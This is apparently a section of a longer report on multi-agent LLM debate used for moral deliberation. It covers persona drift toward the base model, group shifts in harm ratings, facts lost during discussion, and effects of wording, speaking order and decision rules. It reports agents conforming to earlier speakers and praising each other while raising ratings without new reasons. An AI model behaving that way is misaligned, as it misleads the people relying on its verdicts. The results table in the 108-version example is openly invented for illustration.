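A persona is a short passage at the start of an agent's prompt, while the underlying model has learned from an enormous amount of text, and its developers have trained it further to prefer some kinds of answer. Six agents running on one model therefore have different personas but share the same trained dispositions. If those dispositions are strong enough, a debate among a Kantian, a nurse and a disability-rights advocate could reach the same conclusion the model would have reached without the personas.

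There are reasons to expect a deliberation to drift toward the shared model's own views. Each speech makes the transcript longer while the persona stays the same length, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that a model then gives less weight to its original instructions. The paper adds that training rewards agreeable and socially expected answers, which may pull an agent away from an unusual persona. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, so an agent whose persona suits the base model may argue more persuasively than the others.

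*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself. It also cites another study in which telling agents to debate made their personas less stable.

### Republicans and Democrats on one model

The best-known evidence, now old, comes from *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had a language model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, including their views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. One agent from each party then debated with a third agent whose only instruction was "You are an American". The researchers used this default agent to measure the model's own leaning. Before the debate and after every round, each agent privately rated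 how serious the problem was from 0 to 10.

The default agent's position hardly changed, and the partisans moved towards it. With GPT-3.5, the default agent leaned Democratic on every topic except illegal immigration, and on those topics the Republican shifted much more than the Democrat. Where the default agent had no clear leaning, the partisans converged between their starting positions. Most of the change came in the first round.

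The partisans moved towards the model's leaning even without the default agent. Two Republican agents debating each other also became more moderate, whereas like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk among themselves. Ordinary compromise or persuasion by the default agent could still explain some of the shift when it was present.

In the most convincing experiment, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed the model but not the personas. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, for less than ten minutes on 2,000 answers that a Republican agent had given to general questions about politics. When they reran the debates with the same persona instructions, all three agents, including the Democrat, rated climate change as less serious than before and illegal immigration as more serious.

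Newer models may hold a persona better than GPT-3.5 did, but *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found a common pattern of attitude shifts across several later models, including Llama and Gemma, and suggests that training may be the cause. It also found that agents in like-minded groups influence one another, as people do, so the base model may not account for all of the shifts. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published version of the Mistral experiment with personas for ethical theories.

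### Measuring a model's default view

To tell whether a panel has drifted towards its base model's view, a designer has to know what that view is, but the model's answer can change with the wording of the question. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, re-examined a report that GPT-4o gave fewer utilitarian answers to the trolley problem than o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length. The difference came largely from refusals, because GPT-4o's safety training made it reluctant to answer a question of the form "Should I...?" When Himmelreich used other wordings, such as asking whether the act was morally permissible, all four models he tested converged on utilitarian answers.

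A model's default behaviour can also change during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how far models' internal activity moved from the pattern typical of a helpful assistant. The activity stayed close to that pattern throughout conversations about coding and writing, and moved furthest from it in conversations about therapy and philosophy. A long moral debate could therefore lead agents to a different answer from the one the model gives when asked directly.

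A designer should ask the question many times in several wordings, and also run the debate without personas. Zohny could do this with his ventilator case. If o3 chooses the lottery rule most of the time without a persona, two panels choosing it is much weaker evidence for the rule.

### Copies that accept more harm together

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, ran debates of this kind without personas, giving each agent only a name. In one condition, an agent read a moral dilemma alone, wrote a private argument and rated how acceptable the decision was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the other, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds to try to reach a consensus, and then each wrote a private argument and rating. The team tested GPT-4.1 and five open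 models, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ.

Groups gave higher ratings to harming someone for the greater good than agents working alone did. The pooled effect was 0.31 on the *logit scale*, which measures changes in odds. This means the odds of a rating above any given point were about 1.36 times as high in groups. If agents working alone rate an act 4 or higher 30 per cent of the time, groups would do so about 37 per cent of the time.

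The effect was larger, 0.59, for *personal* dilemmas, where someone harms a victim directly, for example by pushing a person to their death to save five others. In the earlier example, this would raise 30 per cent to about 44 per cent. Responses to *impersonal* dilemmas, where the harm comes from something like flipping a switch, did not change significantly. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 shifted most, while GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three.

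One published transcript shows how a rating can climb. Two agents rate a parent's decision to choose one child to hand over to an enemy doctor, who will otherwise kill both. Their ratings, in the order they spoke, were 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6, and in private reflections afterwards one gave 7 and the other 6. The first agent opened by pointing out that the parent acts under duress, which is a good reason to blame the parent less, and the second expanded on this. Neither agent ever argued for a lower score, and after the second introduced the idea of "moral resilience", they mostly praised each other's nuance and treated each increase as a reason for the next.

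This is one example, and most ratings moved far less. A higher rating also isn't necessarily worse, since many people would agree that a parent who saves one child has done nothing unforgivable. But the agents kept raising the rating after they had run out of new reasons, which should worry a panel designer.

The shift doesn't always go towards accepting harm. In a separate set of dilemmas about acting and failing to act, Qwen2.5 groups were less willing than single agents to endorse harmful actions, and GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 groups were less willing to endorse harmful omissions. *CuriousTogether* (2026) tested hard cases about everyday excuses and found that single agents leaned heavily towards "acceptable" while groups leaned towards "unacceptable". The groups were better at spotting a bad excuse, such as taking the dog to the groomer today when the appointment is tomorrow, and worse at accepting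 a good one. By the end, the agents hardly disagreed. More generally, discussion among copies moves the verdict, in a direction that depends on the model and the type of question.

### Consequences, norms and inaction

A person might accept more harm because she cares more about results, because she cares less about moral rules, or because she has become readier to act. Keshmirian and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a questionnaire that psychologists use for the purpose. It varies whether acting has the best results and whether a moral norm allows it, which gives four kinds of scenario:

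| | Best results come from | The norm favours | A general preference for inaction favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-congruent | Acting | Acting | Not acting |
| Action-incongruent | Acting | Not acting | Not acting |
| Omission-congruent | Not acting | Not acting | Not acting |
| Omission-incongruent | Not acting | Acting | Not acting |

Someone who cares only about results would act in the first two kinds of scenario, while someone who cares only about norms would act in the first and last. The familiar trolley dilemmas are all of the second kind, so they can't distinguish a person who cares a lot about saving lives from one who doesn't mind breaking rules.

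Keshmirian and colleagues report that an earlier study using the same questionnaire found that human groups become more utilitarian solely because they grow more sensitive to consequences. They conclude that language models instead become more utilitarian by paying less attention to norms or by being more impartial between strangers and people close to them, depending on the model. GPT-4.1 groups, for example, became more accepting only in action-incongruent scenarios, where breaking a rule has the best results.

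This part of the study is much less secure than the main effect. Across all six models, ratings rose significantly only in action-congruent scenarios. The researchers interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, which would make the models resemble people after all. But consequences and norms both favour acting in those scenarios, so the rise could equally come from greater respect for norms or a greater readiness to act. The text also conflicts with the reported numbers in places. For instance, it describes groups as becoming more impartial, but five of the six models have negative estimates for impartiality. It is reasonable to accept that the ratings shifted and leave the cause open.

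### Would one agent shift by itself?

Agents working alone answered once, while those in groups wrote six speeches and then a reflection. The group instructions also asked for a consensus and invited agents to adjust their opinions. Some or all of the shift could therefore come from the extra turns or the wording of the prompt. In Jang and colleagues' Korean debates, agents that saw only their own earlier speeches ended with nearly the same positions as agents with peers.

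A drift towards the middle of the scale could produce the same pattern. Agents working alone gave personal dilemmas average ratings between 2.66 (GPT-4.1) and 3.56 (QwQ), all below the neutral point of 4. If later answers tend to be more moderate than first ones, these ratings would rise without any change in how the agents weigh lives against rules. The ratings in the transcript about the two children went well past the middle, which doesn't fit this explanation, but one transcript isn't enough to rule it out.

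The missing control would be easy to run. A single agent could write six speeches in a row, rereading only its own, and then give a private rating. If its rating rose as much as a group's, a designer could limit the shift by cutting the number of rounds; otherwise, the designer would have to change what agents hear from one another. Either way, the verdict after six rounds would differ from the model's first answer, so testing a model's moral judgments with single questions is a poor guide to what a panel of its copies would decide.

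### Facts that disappear in discussion

The base model also affects which facts survive a debate. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tracked individual facts through discussions of 710 ethical cases and 1,044 news stories. The ethical cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the researchers kept those on which readers disagreed. The test has four steps:

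1. GPT-5 splits the background of a case into short, separate facts, about 12 for an ethical case and 16 for a news story. It marks about eight of them as critical, meaning that they could affect the answer to a yes-or-no question about the case.
2. It divides the facts into four overlapping sets. Each agent gets one of these partial sets and a starting position, yes or no.
3. Each agent writes an opening post that mentions all its facts. The agents then update their views for three rounds, with instructions to keep the facts they know.
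4. After every round, GPT-5 checks which of the original facts each agent's text still contains.

A fact counts as surviving if at least one agent still mentions it. When every agent could read all the others, these shares of the critical facts survived three rounds:

| Base model | Ethical cases (per cent) | News stories (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7 | 64.8 |
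| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78.3 | 71.5 |

GPT-4.1 agents that could read only some of the others lost the most, about 72 per cent of the critical facts. That figure reflects GPT-4.1 more than multi-agent debate in general, since Qwen agents lost less than a third in every arrangement. GPT-4.1 tends to be brief. When the researchers asked the three models to describe 100 news articles, it averaged 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

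Here the researchers ran the control that was missing from the group ratings. GPT-4.1 agents that revised their own posts without reading anyone else's lost 19 per cent of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with 68 per cent when they read one another's posts, so most of the loss came from the exchange. An agent that has to write one paragraph in reply to several others has less room for its own details.

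The protocol probably made the loss of facts worse. After the opening post, an agent received its own previous post and the others' posts, but not its original list of facts. Once everyone had dropped a fact, nobody could bring it back. Agents that reread the full case before every speech would probably lose far fewer, though Wan and colleagues did not test this. Their suggestions for future systems include a shared record of the evidence and a check on the facts before agents reach a consensus.

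Figures for individual agents are worse still, with losses of 60 to 85 per cent of the critical facts, but they also count newly learned facts as losses. In one ethical case, a woman plans to say nothing more about her boyfriend's expired passport, and so let him miss a holiday they have both paid for. One agent started with six facts, and its final post contained two of them and one it had picked up from others. The score divides the number of facts in both the starting and final sets by the number in either, so the agent got two out of seven, or 28.6 per cent, although it had kept a third of its own facts. The agent first called the woman wrong and ended by saying her choice "isn't wrong", though it still preferred one last reminder.

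The facts that survived were more general than those that disappeared. In 65 per cent of the ethical cases and 58 per cent of the news stories, GPT-5 judged that the surviving facts would significantly mislead a reader. These judgments are rough, and so is the label "critical", on which human annotators agreed only moderately. But the loss of facts can affect verdicts. In ethical cases where people overwhelmingly agreed and the model alone gave the right answer from the full text, the panel's majority got 19 per cent wrong. This doesn't show that discussion makes verdicts worse overall, because the test included only cases the model had already got right, which left no room for improvement.

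### Agreement and the model's first answer

Disagreement shrank along with the evidence. Wan and colleagues measured it by *entropy*, which is highest when a panel is evenly divided and zero when it is unanimous. If p is the share of agents answering yes, the formula is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

A panel of eight has an entropy of 0.69, using natural logarithms, if it is evenly split and 0.38 if it has one dissenter. Among GPT-4.1 agents, entropy fell in every round. The researchers had assigned opposing positions at the start, so a policymaker who read only the last round would not see how much of the disagreement had disappeared.

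To see where the agents converged, Wan and colleagues asked the base model each question directly and compared its answer with the panel's final majority. The two matched in 72 to 76 per cent of cases for GPT-4.1, 66 to 73 per cent for Qwen and 59 to 71 per cent for Gemini. Wan and colleagues consider these rates high. They are clearly above the 50 per cent that two unrelated coin tosses would give, but 24 to 41 per cent of panels still disagreed with their base model. Some matches must also come from the facts of the case, since a good argument should persuade both a panel and a single model.

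The base model therefore has a substantial influence on a panel's verdict, but the panel does not simply repeat the model's first answer. Even a moderate influence matters in a moral parliament, because if the Kantian and utilitarian delegates both drift towards the same view, the credences the user entered affect the outcome less than she thinks.

### Remedies and how far they help

The simplest remedy is to tell agents to be stubborn. In Wan and colleagues' tests, agents told to give up their original view only for overwhelming evidence stayed much more divided than agents given the standard instructions, but they kept only slightly more facts. Stubbornness can also prevent a justified change of mind, for example when a Kantian agent learns that the mother with dementia no longer understands any answer.

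Running agents on different models seems promising because the models' dispositions differ. On the news stories, a panel that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 59.8 per cent of the critical facts, compared with 35.7 per cent for a panel of three GPT versions. Panels made up only of Gemini or only of Qwen kept more, at 64.8 and 71.5 per cent, and the mixed panel came close to the average of its three members, 56 per cent. Most of its advantage over the GPT panel therefore probably came from including models that drop fewer facts, although Wan and colleagues credit the diversity. These results don't show whether mixed panels also give more accurate answers.

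A designer can also repeat the persona during the debate. Leins and colleagues tested this with simulated students who had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and were telling a friend about their school day. Over 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, the students' symptoms tended to fade. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played the students and also rated the symptoms. The remedies reduced the drift by different amounts:

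| Remedy | Reduction in drift (per cent) |
|---|---|
| A fixed two-sentence reminder to follow the persona | 22–27 |
| The full persona, repeated | 35–38 |
| A new instruction that corrects the specific behaviour that drifted | 87 |

None of them eliminated the drift. Waiting until a student had drifted worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule.

The tailored corrections have an advantage in this test that they might not have elsewhere. A separate model wrote them using the difference between the student's current and starting scores on each symptom, and the researchers measured success on the same list of symptoms. A moral panel has no such list, so a designer would have to write one for each theory, with items such as whether the agent still treats a promise as binding when breaking it would do more good. The corrections would also need to allow changes of mind made for reasons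 that count under the theory, because a monitor that only compared the agent with its opening speech would flag any change as an error.

Training can change a model more deeply than any prompt. *Point of Order* (2025) fine-tuned models to simulate speakers in civic meetings, which reduced the average drift in how recognisable each speaker was from 0.128 to 0.080. Drift fell in 12 of 18 comparisons. Taubenfeld and colleagues' quick training of Mistral also suggests that a designer could give a Kantian agent a base model with Kantian leanings. Such training can damage other abilities. With their basic method, the most heavily trained version fell from 59.0 to 48.6 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, though a more refined method changed the model's politics even more and lowered the score by only two points. A panel built this way would need a separately trained model for each theory, and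 the designer's choice of training texts would then determine each agent's view of that theory.

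## How much do the designers' choices decide?

Choosing the texts that train a Kantian agent is one of many decisions behind a verdict. A designer has to settle at least eleven things, roughly in the order below, and each has more than one reasonable answer. For the ventilator case, the alternatives might be:

| Choice | Two reasonable versions |
|---|---|
| Wording of the question | "May doctors move a ventilator?" or "May doctors take a ventilator away from a patient?" |
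| Menu of options | Zohny's four rules, or the same four plus a pure lottery |
| Who is seated | A care ethicist or a legal arbiter |
| Persona text | A list of principles and forbidden moves, or a biography |
| Base model | One model for every agent, or several |
| Speaking order | Everyone answers at once, or one after another |
| Who sees what | The full transcript, or only the last round |
| Instruction | Reach agreement, or find the right answer |
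| Stopping rule | After three rounds, or as soon as everyone agrees |
| Decision rule | A majority, or unanimity |
| Summariser | A model that lists objections, or one that drafts a compromise |

Eleven choices with only two versions each give 2,048 possible designs, and a published debate often uses just one or two of them. Besides Zohny's swap of two personas and the influence of the base model, which earlier sections covered, researchers have measured the effects of several other choices.

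### Wording the question

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is the largest test of how wording affects verdicts. The researchers took 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had a language model rewrite each one in 11 ways. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each judged every version on its own, not as part of a panel. The models could blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or decline to give a verdict. The researchers also varied the instructions for a smaller sample.

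| Change | Verdicts that changed (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None; the model judges the same post again | 8.3 |
| A trivial edit, such as a different detail about the weather | 7.5 |
| A short addition, such as the narrator's self-defence or other people's opinions | 10.8 |
| The story retold in the first person, without the forum's vocabulary | 21.3 |
| The story retold in the third person | 27.3 |
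| The model explains before giving its verdict, instead of after | 22.8 |
| The same instructions, moved to the system message that precedes the user's text | 22.5 |
| No instructions or list of verdicts, only the post | 55.0 |

Trivial edits changed no more verdicts than asking the same question twice did, but retelling the story changed about three times as many. In one post, the narrator had asked a girlfriend whether she was sure she wanted caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four blamed the narrator, though the narrator's behaviour towards the girlfriend was the same.

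The last three rows probably overstate the effect of instructions, because they come from 100 posts that the researchers chose so that four verdicts were equally common. In the full set, the most stable verdict, that the other person is at fault, makes up more than half. For the last row, another model also had to turn free-form advice into a verdict, and two people given the same task agreed on only 66 per cent of answers. Even so, the models were clearly less likely to blame only the narrator when they received only the post (9 per cent of cases) than when they had to give a verdict first (38 per cent).

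Models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts in a similar test. Adding agents to a panel wouldn't solve the problem either, because all the agents read the same question, and a wording that pushes one towards blame will probably push the others the same way.

### Answering together or in turn

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, the same two researchers had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate the 1,000 posts on which Reddit users disagreed most, both in pairs and as a trio. About half of the more than 30,000 debates paired one of these models with DeepSeek or Llama.

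In *simultaneous* debates, both models answered without seeing each other's verdict. If they disagreed, they read each other's verdicts and answered again, for up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 0.6 per cent of debates with Gemini and 3.1 per cent of debates with Claude. Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28 to 41 per cent. Claude and GPT-4.1 disagreed at the start in only 34 per cent of their debates, and Claude changed its verdict in 28 per cent, so it gave up its opening position in most of the debates that began in disagreement.

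When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 became very likely to conform. If Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90 per cent of debates ended in agreement after one round. With the order reversed, 40 per cent did. The figure was 66 per cent when neither model could see the other's answer, so Claude seems to have become less likely to agree once it had read GPT-4.1's verdict.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen summarise this behaviour with two measures. *Inertia* is a model's tendency to repeat its own last verdict, and *conformity* is its tendency to adopt verdicts that others have already given. They estimate both by giving each possible verdict v a score:

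score(v) = θ(v) + φ(v) + α·(1 if the model chose v last round, otherwise 0) + γ₁·(times v came up in earlier rounds) + γ₂·(models that have already chosen v this round)

Here θ(v) is how much the model favours that verdict in general, and φ(v) is how well the verdict suits the particular dilemma. The probability of a verdict is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all five verdicts. Inertia is α, and the two γ terms measure conformity. Raising a score by α multiplies the odds of that verdict by e^α, which gives these odds ratios:

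| | Inertia | Conformity to earlier rounds | Conformity within a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose each model would otherwise have a 20 per cent chance of deciding that nobody is at fault. If one other model has just given that verdict in the same round, the chance rises to 70 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 57 per cent for Gemini, but stays at about 20 per cent for Claude.

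GPT-4.1 had both the highest inertia and the highest conformity within a round. It tended to follow whoever spoke before it and then stick to what it had said. Agents in the Korean debates similarly followed their own earlier speeches much more than their peers'.

The inertia measure can't establish that a model is stubborn, though the word suggests it. The formula has no term for how a model reads a particular dilemma, so a model that repeats its verdict because it still finds the reasons convincing also counts as inert. Adding a term for each debate lowered the estimates but left the main differences between models in place. DeepSeek-V3.2 had high inertia and no tendency to conform, so speaking in turn doesn't make every model conform.

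When three models spoke in turn, almost every debate ended in consensus. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the panel blamed the other person in more than 70 per cent of cases, but not when Claude spoke second. Someone who saw only the unanimous verdicts would not know that the order had affected them. Six agents can speak in 720 orders, too many for a designer to test. The designer can instead draw a new order at random for each run.

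The researchers ran each experiment once, and all three main models are now old. The figures for particular models have probably changed, but newer models could have similar tendencies, and a designer would have to test for them.

### Telling agents to agree, or to be right

By default, the instructions in these debates put the correct verdict first and agreement second. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tried giving the two equal weight, and telling the models that their priority was to convince their opponent. The simultaneous debates that ended without agreement were:

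| Pair | Correctness first (per cent) | Equal weight (per cent) | Convince the opponent (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 9.4 | 6.2 | 18.4 |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 17.4 | 7.3 | 23.9 |

The paper states that equal weight did not produce more consensus, but failures fell in two of the three pairs, and by more than half for the GPT-4.1 and Gemini pair. GPT-4.1 still changed its position much less often than the other two models, so the instructions changed the models' behavior but did not remove the differences between them.

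Instructions can also change the reasons models give more than they change how a debate unfolds. When the researchers told the models to emphasise empathy, GPT-4.1 appealed to it in 49 per cent of its messages in debates with Claude, up from 26 per cent, but the debates ran much as before. Frequent appeals to empathy in a transcript may therefore reflect one line in the prompt.

Telling a model that a debate will follow may change its judgement. Gemini judged the same dilemmas alone and in the opening round of a debate, before it had seen any other answer. It blamed only the other person in about 27 per cent of cases when alone and in 52 per cent when opening a debate. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the cause is uncertain.

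A persona can contain instructions about when to change an answer without the reader noticing. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes a panel for questions with known answers, in which one agent is told not to change its answer unless it finds a real error in its reasoning. Another is told that it can "sometimes be swayed by confident-sounding arguments from others". If a designer gave the first instruction to a Kantian and the second to a care ethicist, the Kantian would probably win more arguments, whatever the merits of the two theories.

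### When to stop and how to count

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) surveyed debate systems and found that 46.4 per cent used a majority vote, 20.6 per cent required consensus and 13.4 per cent had a judge decide. The choice of method can change the result even when the votes are the same. Four of the six agents on Zohny's panel with the Catholic bioethicist chose the lottery rule. That is a majority and just meets the 66 per cent threshold that Kaesberg and colleagues tested, but the panel would have reached no verdict if unanimity had been required.

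Most comparisons of decision rules such as voting and consensus use tasks with known answers. Kaesberg and colleagues found that voting did better on reasoning tasks and consensus slightly better on tasks that test knowledge. In legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that consensus generally worked better for large models and voting for small ones. The paper's explanation is that small models adopt the dominant answer uncritically when under pressure to agree. *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2025) found that picking the best single answer from several models easily beat every form of deliberation it tested.

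Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, also varied the number of rounds and which agents could see which. They averaged the accuracy of panels of five agents over seven tests:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (per cent) | Llama 3.1 8B (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds, everyone sees everyone | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Five rounds, everyone sees everyone | 70.5 | 67.6 |
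| Two rounds, a central agent combines the answers | 65.5 | 60.9 |

Voting without debate did best with both models, and longer debates did worse. Six of the seven tests have fairly clear answers. The seventh, which is closest to a value judgment, asks which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Every method scored between 44 and 54 per cent on it, about the same as chance, so this test doesn't show which method handles values best.

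Choi and colleagues explain their results with a theorem. If agents treat their peers' answers as evidence and only count them, debate leaves the agents' average belief in the correct answer unchanged from round to round. By the same reasoning, no other answer should gain support on average. Yet the groups in Keshmirian and colleagues' study became more accepting of harm, which suggests that agents in moral debates respond to more than the number of peers giving each answer.

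These accuracy figures suggest that extra rounds and pressure to agree can lead agents to adopt one another's mistakes, but they don't show whether a moral panel should vote or seek consensus.

The rule for when to stop a debate also creates a problem. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes majorities that shift as agents keep reasoning, so a majority in one round may be gone in the next. If a debate stops as soon as everyone agrees, the designer can't tell whether the agreement would have lasted. A designer could require the same result in two consecutive rounds, but agents that tend to repeat themselves would easily pass this test.

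### Who writes the compromise

The agents may agree on a text that none of them wrote. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, had three agents debate five dilemmas written to create conflict. One agent represented the person making the decision, one the person most affected and one a third party. The researchers tried four designs on the same dilemmas:

| Design | Debates ending in full agreement (per cent) |
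|---|---|
| Agents choose from a fixed list of actions | 6 |
| Agents may propose actions, and a moderator may suggest a synthesis | 9 |
| Agents respond to the moderator's synthesis by accepting it, accepting it with changes or rejecting it | 0 |
| The moderator writes the requested changes into a new proposal, and agents accept or reject it | 95 |

The 95 per cent figure is 78 of the 82 debates that reached the final vote. The researchers had planned 100 debates, but in the other 18 the moderator never produced a synthesis to vote on.

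In the design with no full agreement, no agent rejected the synthesis, but each wanted a different change. The final design tried to meet those requests but removed the option to request more changes, so an agent that was still somewhat dissatisfied had to accept or block the whole proposal. Cooper and Velásquez interpret acceptance as evidence that the agents revised their positions. Some probably did, but the experiment can't separate that from the effect of removing an option. Letting agents request changes to the second proposal too would help to separate the two.

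Each of the four votes against a final proposal came from an agent whose interests it damaged, such as the one representing future pedestrians in a case about self-driving cars. Reporting only the consensus rate would leave out these objections. Cooper and Velásquez warn that agreement among agents is not the consent of the people the agents represent.

Some systems let a judge model settle disputes. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), the judge decides whether each criticism or its rebuttal succeeds. It can't see the debaters' personas, which should prevent it from favouring a speaker. But its settings include an ethical system and how much weight to give it relative to logic. If a designer chose utilitarianism, that theory would influence the judgement of every exchange, even if only one of six agents argued for it.

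### One deliberation, 108 versions

A designer who can't justify a single version of each choice can run several and report how much the verdict varies. For the ventilator case, she might combine:

- two protocols: agents answer simultaneously or in turn;
- three panels: Zohny's two, and a third that includes a patient's relative and a hospital manager;
- two menus: Zohny's four rules, and the same four plus a pure lottery;
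- three base models;
- three decision rules: most first choices, ranked-choice voting and Borda points.

Multiplying these gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 108 versions. She needs only 36 debates if each agent ranks all the options, because she can then count the same ballots in three ways.

There appears to be no published study of this kind for a moral panel, so the following results are invented to show what a report could look like. Zohny's lottery rule wins in 58 versions (54 per cent), reallocation in 27 (25 per cent), the one-time rule in 14 (13 per cent) and the pure lottery in 9 (8 per cent). The designer then works out how often the lottery rule wins under each version of each choice:

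| Choice | Share of versions in which the lottery rule wins (per cent) | Gap between highest and lowest (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86, 50, 25 | 61 |
| Menu | 65, 43 | 22 |
| Decision rule | 61, 56, 44 | 17 |
| Panel | 58, 56, 47 | 11 |
| Protocol | 56, 52 | 4 |

On these numbers, the verdict depends mostly on which company's model the designer used, so "the panel chose the lottery rule" would be a misleading summary. The lottery rule also loses some support when agents have another option.

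Some of these gaps could be due to chance. If the designer runs each debate once, she has 12 debates per model and 18 per menu or protocol. If outcomes vary as much as coin tosses, chance alone could produce gaps of about 40 points between models and 33 between menus, so only the model's effect would be clear. Running each debate ten times would reduce these margins to about 13 and 10 points. The menu's effect would then be clear too, but the effects of the panel and the protocol would still be doubtful.

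Averages can also hide a choice that affects models in opposite directions. Speaking in turn made GPT-4.1 follow the previous speaker but had little such effect on Claude. If it pushed one model towards the lottery rule and another away from it, the average gap between protocols could be only 4 points even though the protocol strongly affected both. The designer should therefore also compare the protocols separately for each model.

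The closest existing work is the study of wording, which combined 12 versions of the stories with different instructions and four models. Verdicts under any two sets of structured instructions matched about 68 per cent of the time. A hospital would learn more from a similar table of results for a panel of agents than from another transcript.

### A flaw, or a fact about committees?

A designer can get a different verdict by changing the set-up, but this does not prove that simulated deliberation is worthless, because the decisions of human committees also depend on their rules. A jury that must be unanimous may fail to reach a verdict where a majority would have convicted, and a chair who decides which options to put to a vote can influence the result. Few people conclude from this that committees are pointless, but they do expect the rules to be public and fixed in advance.

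*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) goes further and argues that Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out an optimal decision process. The theorem proves that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once. Some methods can still be better than others. A hospital could have a sound reason to require near-unanimity before doctors may remove a ventilator, but only a simple majority for less drastic rules. The designer has to choose which condition to give up, and should explain why.

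The comparison with committees works for choices that people can reasonably argue about, such as who gets a seat, which options are open and how large a majority is enough. These choices ought to affect the verdict. If adding a ventilator user to the panel never changed the verdict, the process would not be taking her perspective into account.

Speaking order and the position of the instructions in a prompt give no moral reason to prefer one verdict over another. A triage rule isn't justified by the nurse having spoken before the Kantian. When such details change the verdict, the system has a fault, and the designer should randomise them and average the results. Wording is harder to classify. Retelling a story in the third person may remove hints about the narrator's attitude, and someone could think those hints relevant. But if two descriptions of the ventilator case contain the same facts,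 a hospital should get the same advice from both.

Designers of simulations also need to be more open than committees, because simulations are so easy to repeat. A committee usually meets once, and its members would object if the chair repeated the meeting until she got the result she wanted. A designer can run 108 debates overnight and publish only the one she likes, and a reader who sees one careful transcript can't tell that the others exist. Designers should therefore list the versions before running any of them and publish every result.

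Even a complete list of versions reflects the designer's judgment about what to vary. All 108 versions of the ventilator debate, for example, use the same description of the shortage, and in all of them the hospital can't borrow machines. People who expect to lose from the verdict are the most likely to notice such an omission, so before she starts, the designer should ask them which versions to add.

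## Do the arguments for group deliberation hold when every speaker runs on one model?

A designer who publishes every version of a debate still has to explain why six agents would reach a better answer than one. The usual reasons come from theories about groups of people, who have different experiences and make different mistakes. Agents that share a base model may not differ in these ways.

### The jury theorem

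The oldest argument is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it covers groups that choose between two options by majority vote, like a jury deciding whether a defendant is guilty. The theorem assumes that voters are *competent* (each is more likely to be right than wrong) and *independent* (one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely). If both conditions hold, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

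Suppose seven independent voters are each right 60 per cent of the time. The chance that at least four of them are right is

35 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4³ + 21 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4² + 7 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4 + 0.6⁷ ≈ 0.71

With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. The theorem also works in reverse. If seven voters are each right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 29 per cent of the time, and *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that adding more such voters drives this figure towards zero. If a base model leans towards the wrong answer, a bigger panel of its copies therefore doesn't protect against the error.

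Independence is the harder condition for copies to meet. Seven agents that always make the same mistakes are right 60 per cent of the time, however they vote. For cases in between, let r be the correlation between any two agents' errors. The average of n votes then varies (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times as much as a single vote, while the average of m independent votes varies 1/m times as much. Setting the two equal gives the panel's *effective size*:

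m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

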